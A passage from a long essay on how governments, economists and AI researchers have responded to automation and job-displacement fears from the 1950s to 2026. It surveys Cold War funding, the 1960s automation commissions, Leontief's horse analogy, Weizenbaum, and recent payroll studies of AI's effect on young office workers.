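The Soviet example supports his argument less than it seems to. In the early 1950s Soviet philosophers and journalists denounced Wiener's cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, so the revulsion was at least partly official ideology, and a government can suppress a field in ways nervous customers can't. Soviet engineers still kept building computers, and secrecy and poor electronic parts might also explain why they were behind.

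If the Soviet Union was behind because its leaders disliked thinking machines, the United States did not need to hurry. Armer's conclusion follows only if the Soviets had overcome that dislike and were catching up, or if Americans were about to make the same mistake.

Still, it was a clever argument to use on people who were afraid of intelligent machines, because Armer did not have to prove that the machines were harmless. He only had to make his readers more afraid of falling behind the Soviet Union. Fear of being made redundant was a reason to spend less on AI, but readers who accepted his argument now had a reason to spend more, even if they were just as worried about the machines as before.

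### Sponsors with nothing to sell

In the United States, the second fear had much more money behind it. The Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Newell and Simon's early work. McCarthy and Minsky got their start at MIT when they ran into Jerome Wiesner, who headed a military-funded laboratory, in a corridor. By McCarthy's account, they asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a key punch, and Wiesner replied, "And how about six graduate students?" He had promised to support six mathematicians on a big military contract and did not know what to do with them.

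These were small projects. In 1962 the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) opened an office for computing research, which, according to the National Research Council, "radically changed the scale of research in AI". MIT's Project MAC, which ARPA supported, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. That share, roughly $770,000 a year, was about a hundred times the Rockefeller grant for Dartmouth, and ARPA attached few specific objectives to it. ARPA provided most of the country's support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s.

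J. C. R. Licklider, the office's first director, justified the spending by arguing that AI was a key to better systems for military command and control. Unlike IBM, he did not have to sell the results to office managers who might find them threatening. Fear of thinking machines would be most likely to slow research at a company in IBM's position.

The hostility may still have slowed AI research. With IBM's full support as well as ARPA's, the field might have grown faster, and IBM, which had thousands of business customers, would probably have tried to get AI into offices sooner. As it was, the people AI might replace had little occasion to resist it. In her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck predicted "mighty resistance" to any program that replaced well-paid professionals. She added that nobody had recorded any yet, because nobody had had the resources to move such programs out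 of the laboratory on a large scale.

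## How did governments and AI researchers answer the automation alarms of the 1960s to 1980s?

Hardly anyone in American government or AI research answered the automation alarms of these decades by proposing to slow the technology down. The government promised to create enough demand to keep people in work. Some AI researchers also expected full employment, and others wanted everyone to share the income from automation. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was unusual in arguing that people should refuse to give computers certain tasks.

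### The Triple Revolution

American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, as Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*. Unemployment rose slowly over the same period, and many people blamed automation.

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about it. Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Robert Heilbroner and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. The three revolutions were in weapons, in human rights and in "cybernation", which meant combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee was most concerned with cybernation, and argued roughly as follows:

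1. Most people can buy things only because they have jobs.
2. Machines can now produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour.
3. Workers who lose their jobs have little to spend, so firms sell less and dismiss more workers.
4. Poverty therefore persists in a country that could produce enough for everyone.

The committee concluded that "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken" and that the government should guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. Wiener had feared the same kind of unemployment in 1949 but had looked for someone trustworthy to own the machines.

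The official unemployment rate had stayed at or above 5.5% since 1960. The committee thought actual unemployment was much higher, because the statistics leave out people who have given up looking for work. It estimated that more than 8 million Americans wanted jobs but had none, twice the official count. It also calculated that private industry, by its own efforts, had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962.

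These figures show a shortage of jobs, but not that machines caused it. Firms also stop hiring when customers spend too little, and the government can address that without breaking the link between jobs and incomes.

The committee rejected a suggestion that industry slow technological change to give itself time to adapt, and it wanted public planners to encourage cybernation. Yet the last of its nine proposals for the transition was to use government licensing to regulate the "speed and direction of cybernation", so it would have accepted some restraint to reduce hardship. Most of the other proposals would have created ordinary jobs in teaching, public works and housing. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald dissented from the job proposals because they expected machines to take the new jobs too. Their position was more consistent than their colleagues', since creating jobs cannot work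 for long in a country that is running out of work.

### "Jobs, not work"

The White House replied politely that President Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. He signed the law creating it in August 1964. Its fourteen members included the economist Robert Solow and Walter Reuther, the union leader to whom Wiener had written. Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM joined later but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

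In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress distinguished two questions that the Triple Revolution committee had treated as one. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work", the commission wrote. Technology helps to determine which workers lose their jobs, and where, but the total number out of work depends mostly on how much people, firms and governments spend.

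The commission supported this with arithmetic. Unemployment falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for any fall in working hours. The commission expected productivity to rise by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours had been falling by 0.3% or 0.4%. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year just to keep unemployment from rising. The commission was not complacent, because the American economy had seldom grown by more than 3.5% a year for long.

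It made a separate recommendation for each of three groups:

- For people with reasonably marketable skills, the government should use tax cuts and public spending to keep demand high.
- For people who still could not compete for jobs, it should pay for useful work in places such as hospitals, schools and parks. The commission proposed starting with 500,000 jobs at a cost of perhaps $2 billion, or $4,000 a job.
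- For people who could not or should not work, it should provide a minimum income.

The commission also considered slowing productivity growth. It accepted that this might raise employment in the short run, but called it "utterly self-defeating" because wages and living standards would suffer. The chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote in an introduction that was not part of the official report that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down" technological progress.

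Unemployment fell from 5.1% when Congress passed the law to 4.0% when the commission finished writing and, according to Conversable Economist (2014), 3.8% by the month of publication. The commission credited much of this fall to the 1964 tax cuts, and noted that young, unskilled and Black workers had gained more than their share of the new jobs. This is good evidence against the Triple Revolution committee's claim that the same groups were being exiled from the economy. If machines had made these workers unemployable, so many of them would not have found jobs when spending rose.

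The Vietnam War makes the evidence slightly less clear, because military spending also creates jobs, and the committee had warned that such spending was hiding the effects of cybernation. But the war cannot explain much of the improvement in 1964, before the United States sent large numbers of troops there.

The commission got the averages right, but that was little comfort to people whom machines had already displaced. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, and the commission wrote that too many of them had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency.

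The commission also looked only ten years ahead, as Congress had asked. It found that productivity was growing faster than before the war, but saw no "sharp break" and expected none within the decade. It could therefore be right about the 1960s even if the Triple Revolution committee was right about a later period.

### Why Simon expected full employment

Herbert Simon, who had helped write the Logic Theorist, predicted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. But he expected full employment, because he thought people would have a comparative advantage in some kinds of work. Ricardo had used this idea to explain why two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

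Suppose a firm has one machine and one clerk, who can do the following:

| | Invoices checked in an hour | Letters answered in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Clerk | 5 | 4 |

The machine is 20 times as fast as the clerk at checking invoices, but only five times as fast at answering letters. If the clerk spends an hour answering four letters, she saves the machine 12 minutes, in which it can check 20 invoices. She would need four hours to check that many herself. So if the machine has more work than it can finish, the firm gains by giving her the letters, although the machine is better at both jobs.

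The example shows that the clerk can be useful, but not that she can live on her pay. If the machine costs $50 an hour to run and can answer the four letters she answers in an hour for $10, the firm will not pay her more than $10 an hour. If a new machine does the same work for $5 an hour, the firm will pay her at most $1 an hour. Wiener's man with a shovel had the same problem.

The clerk would be no worse off if everything she bought also became ten times cheaper. Machines might well make her clothes and furniture cheaper, but her rent depends partly on the price of land, which machines cannot produce and may also require. Comparative advantage therefore fails to protect workers once machines are so cheap that the best wage a person can earn doesn't cover the cost of living. It can fail sooner if supervising a person and correcting her mistakes costs more than her work is worth.

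Simon's two forecasts were compatible, because a machine that can do a job may cost more than the person doing it. But machines could not do all human work by 1985, so nobody found out whether full employment would have survived.

Heilbroner was one of Simon's main opponents. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes his warning that, as machines took over more tasks, "human labor itself" was being "gradually rendered redundant". In a review of Simon's book, reproduced on A Technology Job Is No Excuse, he mocked Simon's forecast that a typical family would earn $28,000 a year at 1966 prices by the early 2000s. Heilbroner wrote that if incomes kept growing like that, they would reach $224,000 within a hundred years, and surely people would stop wanting more long before then.

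Simon (1966) replied in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, asking whether Heilbroner thought the two of them would have trouble spending $28,000. He wrote that the world's economic problems were "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance", and that people should save their worrying for things like poverty and the bomb. He listed Heilbroner among the "criers of alarm" in *The Automation Bogy*, published in *Dissent*.

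Simon was right that people were far from having enough, but he was too optimistic about growth. The $28,000 he predicted equals about $170,000 in 2006 dollars, more than twice the average American family's income that year. Even people with unlimited wants may choose to buy everything from machines, though, so being right about demand did not settle whether anyone would need human workers.

### If people were horses

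The economist Wassily Leontief, who later won a Nobel Prize, made this point when he reviewed the commission's report for The New York Review of Books in December 1966. He gave the example of horses in the United States, whose number rose until 1910, when there were about 20 million. They had been eating more oats per head and working shorter hours. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them.

Leontief imagined a "National (Horse) Commission" meeting in 1907. Its staff would have projected the past growth in horse employment and calculated how much demand had to rise to keep every horse in work. If horses could have voted, the government would have cut taxes and spent more. But "no amount of deficit spending could have delayed a sad ending", because farmers and hauliers with more money would have bought more tractors and trucks.

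Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Labor in the Second Machine Age* that only three million horses were left by 1960. Comparative advantage did not save the other horses. A horse could still pull a plough, but for most farmers the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping one. Brynjolfsson and McAfee date the comparison of workers to horses to 1983, but Leontief had already published it in 1966.

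The usual reply is that people are not much like horses. They can learn new occupations, and they often want another person to teach their children or nurse them when they are ill. They can also own property and vote. The ability to learn new occupations matters only while there are some that machines cannot do more cheaply. The preference for human teachers and nurses is more durable, but nobody knows how many jobs it would preserve.

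Leontief himself had noted the third difference. He wrote that horses with stocks and bonds would have prospered long after the working horses lost their jobs, and that people would never let what happened to horses happen to them. He concluded that the real issue was how to divide income between workers and owners, and that in a rich democracy this increasingly depended on votes. So this part of the reply gives people a reason to expect an income but not a job.

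Leontief also distrusted one of the commission's main measures, output per hour of work. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) gives the example of telephone operators. As automatic exchanges spread, the number of calls per operator rises quickly until only one operator remains, and it becomes infinite when she loses her job. Rising output per hour can therefore mean either that workers are contributing more or that employers hardly need them.

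He returned to the subject in 1982, although he knew that past technology had raised living standards, as Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out. By then his remedy was a shorter working week with no cut in pay.

### Who would pay people without jobs?

Several AI researchers agreed with Leontief that income was the problem. In 1962, Selfridge had proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would take a job at half the money.

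He did not work out the cost. Suppose a job pays $100 a week and being unemployed pays $200. If one person in twenty is out of work, the payments come to about a tenth of everyone else's wages, which a government could raise in taxes. If half the population is out of work, they come to twice the total wage bill, so most of the money would have to come from the people who own the machines. The scheme would also make unpleasant jobs such as coal mining hard to fill, because few miners would give up $100 a week to keep working, though many scientists might.

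In *Peoples' Capitalism* (1976), the American robotics engineer James Albus proposed a national investment fund through which the public would own part of automated industry. The fund would pay its profits to citizens as dividends, so anyone who lost a job to a robot would still receive part of what the robot earned. Wiener had suggested to Reuther a similar plan, but it would have helped only workers whose union owned machines.

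Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher of the time, used Albus's ideas in "Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income" (1984). He expected AI to drastically reduce the need for human labour, and thought people should be glad, since most would rather be doing something other than their jobs. He thought they were afraid because they needed the income and believed they needed the work. He argued that distributing income in other ways would remove the first reason, and he expected the need for work to prove largely illusory.

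Rosenberg (1988), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*, called Nilsson's vision "almost purely utopian". He complained that nobody had explained how a capitalist country would come to pay people for wealth they had not helped to produce. Profits from minerals, oil and timber, he pointed out, went mostly to the companies that extracted them, with only a small share going to the state, and he saw no reason why profits from AI should be different.

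Rosenberg asked a good question but overlooked Alaska, which had paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. That fund shows voters can secure a share of new wealth. But its dividends were far too small to live on, and most Alaskans still had jobs. A country that relied on such payments for most people's income would need to take much more from the owners, who would have much more reason to resist.

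### Tasks for people only

Weizenbaum's objection had little to do with income. In 1966 he described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, explains that it worked by matching patterns. If a user mentioned her mother, the program asked to hear more about her family, and if she wrote that something "always" happened, it asked for an example. When nothing matched, it could return to an earlier remark containing "my".

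People treated ELIZA as though it understood them, and some suggested that programs like it could provide cheap therapy on a large scale. This shocked Weizenbaum, who knew how simple the program was. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that it was false and morally wrong to think of people as information-processing machines.

He thought researchers should avoid two kinds of project, or at least approach them with great caution. He called the first kind "obscene". It included connecting an animal's brain to a computer and replacing people in work that depends on respect, understanding and love. The second kind had irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. He worried about machines that recognise speech, for instance, because governments could use them to listen to far more telephone calls than human agents could.

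Weizenbaum's argument is moral, so unlike most predictions about what computers can never do, it does not weaken as they improve. He could accept that a machine might one day be an effective therapist and still say that nobody should use it. This is also the weakest part of his position, because a patient who cannot find or afford a human therapist may prefer a machine to nothing, and Weizenbaum would need to explain why her preference should not count.

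Other AI researchers reacted angrily. Grabiner reports that some attacked his scientific competence and others defended technology in general, which he had never opposed. Rosenberg recalls that they derided his warning about telephone surveillance and called him paranoid.

Weizenbaum's appeal to love and trust was part of a wider change. Philosophers since Aristotle had distinguished people from animals and machines mainly by their ability to reason. Hong finds that in the 1960s, as computers began to do things that looked like reasoning, writers increasingly said that feeling set people apart. The psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote in 1963 that computer intelligence "has no emotional basis" and was therefore unsuitable for social decisions. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski thought that a computer might learn not to repeat an action because it had hit someone, but that only a person could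 decide not to repeat it because it had embarrassed someone.

Hong's examples show that this idea was popular, but not that it was new or that everyone shared it. Jefferson had already demanded in 1949 that a machine write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Hong also describes military strategists of the 1960s, such as Herman Kahn, who treated emotion as a source of error. They would presumably have considered a machine's lack of emotion an advantage.

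Moving the boundary between people and machines from intelligence to feeling may protect people's standing, at least until machines seem to have feelings too. It protects their jobs only where employers or customers will pay for feeling. Sympathy is part of what patients want from a nurse, but few people care what a clerk feels while checking invoices.

### Why so few people wanted to slow down

Congress did not ask the commission whether to slow automation, which partly explains its answer. The law that created the commission told it to recommend ways to "support and promote technological change" and to share the costs, so commissioners who wanted to slow automation would have had to reject half of their instructions.

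Both sides also believed that automation was making the country richer. The Triple Revolution committee needed cybernation to pay for its guaranteed income, and the commission needed rising productivity to pay for its minimum income. If machines produce enough for everyone but some people go without, redistributing the goods seems more sensible than producing fewer. Once unemployment had fallen to 4%, few politicians had reason to consider a more drastic remedy.

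Many people also doubted that slowing down was possible. Burck wrote in *Fortune* that nobody could shelve the computer "any more than the telescope or the steam engine". Armer had already argued that the United States must not fall behind the Soviet Union. AI researchers had another reason to oppose a slowdown, since it might have put them out of work first.

These were better reasons to let automation in general proceed than to allow every use of it. A government can replace lost wages, so people who feared mainly for their incomes could reasonably accept the machines and ask for a share of the proceeds. Wiener and Weizenbaum, who did want limits, were often worried about harms that an income could not make up for, such as a computer launching a missile that no one could recall, or a patient having a therapist that did not understand her.

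## Has automation made workers redundant, and is AI doing so now?

Automation has made many workers redundant, but not yet workers in general. AI has not caused widespread job losses so far. In the United States, however, employers have cut back on hiring young people for office work that AI can do, and AI is probably one of the reasons.

Simon and Leontief disagreed in the 1960s about whether displaced workers would always find other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, which includes both displacement and productivity effects, helps show what their disagreement depends on.

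### When does automation raise wages?

If all tasks carry equal weight, labour's share of income is the share of tasks that people do, and the average wage is that share multiplied by output per worker. Suppose 100 workers do 80% of the tasks in a small economy that produces $10,000 worth of goods a day. They receive $8,000 between them, or $80 each. New machines then take over some of their tasks, leaving them with 70%. If output stays the same, the average wage falls to $70. To bring it back to $80, output must rise by 14.3%, to about $11,430 ($8,000 ÷ 0.7). A 10% rise in output would bring the average wage to only $77, while a 20% rise would bring it to $84.

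*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives the same rule in terms of growth: wage growth equals growth in output per worker minus the rate at which labour's share falls. The rule concerns average wages, which could rise to $84 while some workers earn much more than before and others much less.

People can also regain part of their share when new tasks appear. Suppose production has ten tasks, of which people used to do eight and now do seven. If people take on a new task that replaces one a machine was doing, they are back to eight out of ten. But if the new tasks don't replace any old ones, people would need to take on five to regain the same share, twelve out of fifteen.

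This remedy works only if people do the new tasks. If two new tasks are added to the original ten and machines do both, people do seven of the twelve, and their share falls to 58%. People have usually done new work first, and engineers have built machines for it later. A machine that could learn a new job as quickly and cheaply as a person would remove this delay.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's simulated share of income settles at about 40% if no new tasks for people appear, and at about 60% if new tasks roughly balance automation. The modellers chose how strongly new tasks would offset automation, so the results illustrate how much that assumption matters but are not evidence about which outcome is more likely.

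### Farms, new job titles and robots

Until now, new work for people has kept appearing. About 41% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and 2% in 2000, yet a larger share of the population had paid work at the end of the century, partly because many more women had jobs. The economist David Autor argued in 2015 that there were still so many jobs because technology had created more work than it destroyed, according to the summary in *AI Civilization and the Transformation of Work* (2026).

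Autor and colleagues later used eight decades of census records to estimate how much of this work was new. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) reports their finding that roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

It is less clear whether computers sped up the creation of new work. By Autor and colleagues' count, job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000. But the economist Jeffrey Lin's count shows a fall, from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000. A new title may also be a new name for old work. Even when the work is new, it often goes to people other than those who lost the old jobs.

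Industrial robots provide clearer evidence of displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007, some of which had more of the industries that were adopting robots. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, figures that *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) also cites.

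These effects are large relative to the small number of robots. In an area with 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them in work, one more robot per thousand workers means 60 robots. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in the employment rate means 200 fewer people with jobs, or more than three for each robot. So the displacement effect can outweigh the productivity effect for years in the places where machines arrive, even while national employment is growing.

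### A forecast about 47% of jobs

In the best-known forecast of this period, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of machine learning researchers, they first judged by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. They then used an algorithm to estimate the probability of computerisation for all 702 occupations in their data, based on how much each required skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They counted occupations with a probability above 70% as high risk.

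Critics objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. A bookkeeper who spends half her time advising clients is harder to replace than one who only enters figures. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) used surveys of individual workers' tasks to estimate that only about 9% of jobs in 21 richer countries were at high risk. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) notes that estimates based on tasks are often lower than those based on whole occupations.

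By 2023, ten years after Frey and Osborne published their estimate, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls, and unemployment was below 4%. Frey and Osborne estimated what computers might become able to do within up to two decades and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear, so these figures don't quite refute them. But many people read the 47% as a forecast of job losses, and as a forecast it was badly wrong about the first decade.

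Their ranking of occupations has not held up well either. They gave accountants and auditors a 94% chance of computerisation, and application software developers only about 4%. Software development is now among the occupations where researchers worry most about AI's effect on young workers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed evidence about AI and jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. *Canaries* uses records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, up to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks were to automation by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

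The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs each had at the start, the exposed occupations would now have 89 and the others 110, which is 19% fewer and matches the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

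On the simpler measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. This is a smaller increase than the headline figures suggest. The 2025 versions gave relative declines of 13% and then 16%, but those came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at individual firms.

They also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to examine how people use AI in each occupation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users tended to hand tasks over to Claude. It did not fall in the same way where users tended to work with Claude on a task, although later usage data gave more mixed results for this group. The displacement effect would produce this pattern, but there is no obvious reason why a general slump in office work would.

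Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at replacing knowledge that people can learn from a textbook, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things they picked up on the job, such as which clients will complain and which rules are not enforced. This is plausible, and it resembles Turing's remark that experts become replaceable once someone can turn their technique into instructions. But occupations that rely on textbook knowledge are also the ones that employ graduates, and the researchers could not clearly separate the two factors.

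### Why hiring can fall without layoffs

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell because employers hired fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers of all ages became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, whether by choice or not. The drop was at least as large for young workers in the most exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed.

A firm can shrink in this way because some of its staff leave every year. Suppose an insurance company has 100 claims clerks, of whom 15 retire or resign each year, and it normally hires 15 replacements. If AI lets the remaining clerks handle more claims, the company might hire only nine. At the end of the year it has 94 clerks and has dismissed nobody. Its staff has fallen by 6%, and openings for newcomers by 40%.

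Most employers would prefer hiring fewer people to dismissing staff. They avoid severance pay and resentment, keep the staff who know the work, and can start hiring again if the software works less well than they hoped. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reports that, where AI can automate many tasks, personnel executives see its effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in dismissals.

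In the everyday British sense, nobody has made these young people redundant, because they never had the jobs. They cannot claim redundancy pay, and an applicant who receives no reply cannot know whether AI was the reason. Employers may suffer later too, since a firm that trains few beginners will eventually run short of experienced staff, unless AI can replace those staff by then.

Less hiring does not prove that AI is responsible, because a general slowdown also hurts first-time job seekers more than people who already have jobs. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, who depend heavily on new openings. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that mostly do not require a degree. They also cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed occupations.

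### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused, and there are several other candidates.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and some economists blamed them for the fall in hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accepted that interest rates affect employment overall but argued that they do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately in occupations exposed to AI. Their August update supports this argument. Young people's employment fell about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the figure. The gap also kept growing after rates began to fall.

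Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation makes much more difference. It shrank the 18 points to about 9, and the result was only weakly significant. This could mean that something other than AI has harmed young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers were trying to measure. They therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

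Some of the decline also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic, when many people could do them from home. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of this fall reversed the earlier rise. The other 17 are harder to explain as a return to normal, because employment was already back at its earlier level by November 2022.

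The payroll records may also exaggerate what has happened in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large national survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differed mostly in education, health care and public administration. ADP's sample has few very small firms, so some young people may have found work with employers outside it.

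These checks make it reasonable to believe that young Americans are finding it harder to enter exposed office jobs, partly because of AI. They give much less reason to believe that AI accounts for the full 19%, or that the figure applies to every industry. A reviewer in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* goes further, calling claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too dismissive of the payroll evidence, although the reviewer is right that the research is at an early stage.

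### Denmark

Research from Denmark gives the best reason to doubt that AI is responsible. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours to compare chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots became available. In the 2025 version of their paper, they found no significant effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations and ruled out average effects larger than 1% (reported in FlowingData, 2025).

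A revised version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), reached much the same conclusion with a slightly wider margin, ruling out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. It found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

But chatbots had changed what people did at work. Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks in the same job. About 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% at other workplaces. Users were also somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few changed occupation to raise the average.

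Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But it had not declined more at workplaces that encouraged their staff to use chatbots than at workplaces that didn't. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect firms that had adopted it to hire fewer of them.

This result is evidence against blaming AI, but AI could still be responsible in at least three ways that a comparison of the two kinds of workplace could miss. First, many people at the other workplaces used AI too. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work. Second, some firms may have stopped hiring before they adopted AI because they expected it to do the work soon. Third, a firm without AI may have hired fewer people because it lost customers to a firm with it.

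The Danish records also end in December 2024. People then mostly used AI through chatbots, and employers had much less access to agents that could carry out long tasks by themselves. The American gap has widened since then, so the Danish results are better evidence about the first two years of chatbots than about 2026.

Rising average pay does not rule out harm to beginners either. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in highly exposed American occupations rose after ChatGPT's release. AI may have made these workers more productive. But average earnings also rise when an occupation takes on fewer low-paid beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. Among people who stayed in the same job, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that basic pay had grown slightly more slowly in exposed occupations.

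### Why national figures show so little

The Budget Lab at Yale University has regularly checked whether AI is affecting overall American employment. It measures how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, because large-scale replacement by AI would shrink the share of workers in occupations AI can do. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes a broadly stable labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. According to Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but this began before AI was widely used, and exposure to AI was unrelated to changes in employment. A year later, the lab still found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), which cites an analysis dated 14 October.

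These findings are compatible with the payroll evidence. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers therefore amounts to at most about 0.6% of all jobs, which a measure of the whole labour market could easily miss. Such a measure could also miss a profession that stopped hiring beginners but kept everyone else, because the profession's share of all workers would hardly change at first.

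The evidence on new graduates is mixed too. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found that recent graduates' unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

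But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying industries.

These results differ partly because they concern different people and different losses. Fairlie and Wu looked mostly at graduates in general, so a problem confined to a few subjects would be harder to see in their results. Unemployment is also a poor measure of redundancy when people cannot afford to stay unemployed. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, although she may earn far less than she expected. Similarly, most handloom weavers in the early nineteenth century stayed in work while their pay collapsed.

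### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers had never hired them.

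The number of missing jobs is the difference between the jobs that exist and the jobs that a trend would have produced, so it depends on the trend chosen. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, gives a figure twice as large. It assumes that jobs in five office-based industries would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as they did from 2015 to 2019. Assuming 1.4% instead would eliminate more than a third of the missing jobs.

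Levanon argues that technology firms' overhiring during the pandemic does not fully explain the gap. The information industry, the closest to technology, accounts for less than a tenth of it, and most of the rest is in fields such as banking, insurance, consulting and law. He also points out that output in these industries kept growing, and that the gap is widening, whereas one caused by a temporary shock should narrow.

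Rising output with fewer workers could mean that AI is doing some of the work, but firms can also raise output per worker by cutting staff they never really needed, sending work abroad or using older software better. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, because white-collar employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release, when few large companies could have reorganised around it. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that these industries had started cutting jobs long before advances in AI threatened wider losses.

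*Fewer Rungs* cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Its evidence on beginners points more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. Other differences between the industries could also explain this result.

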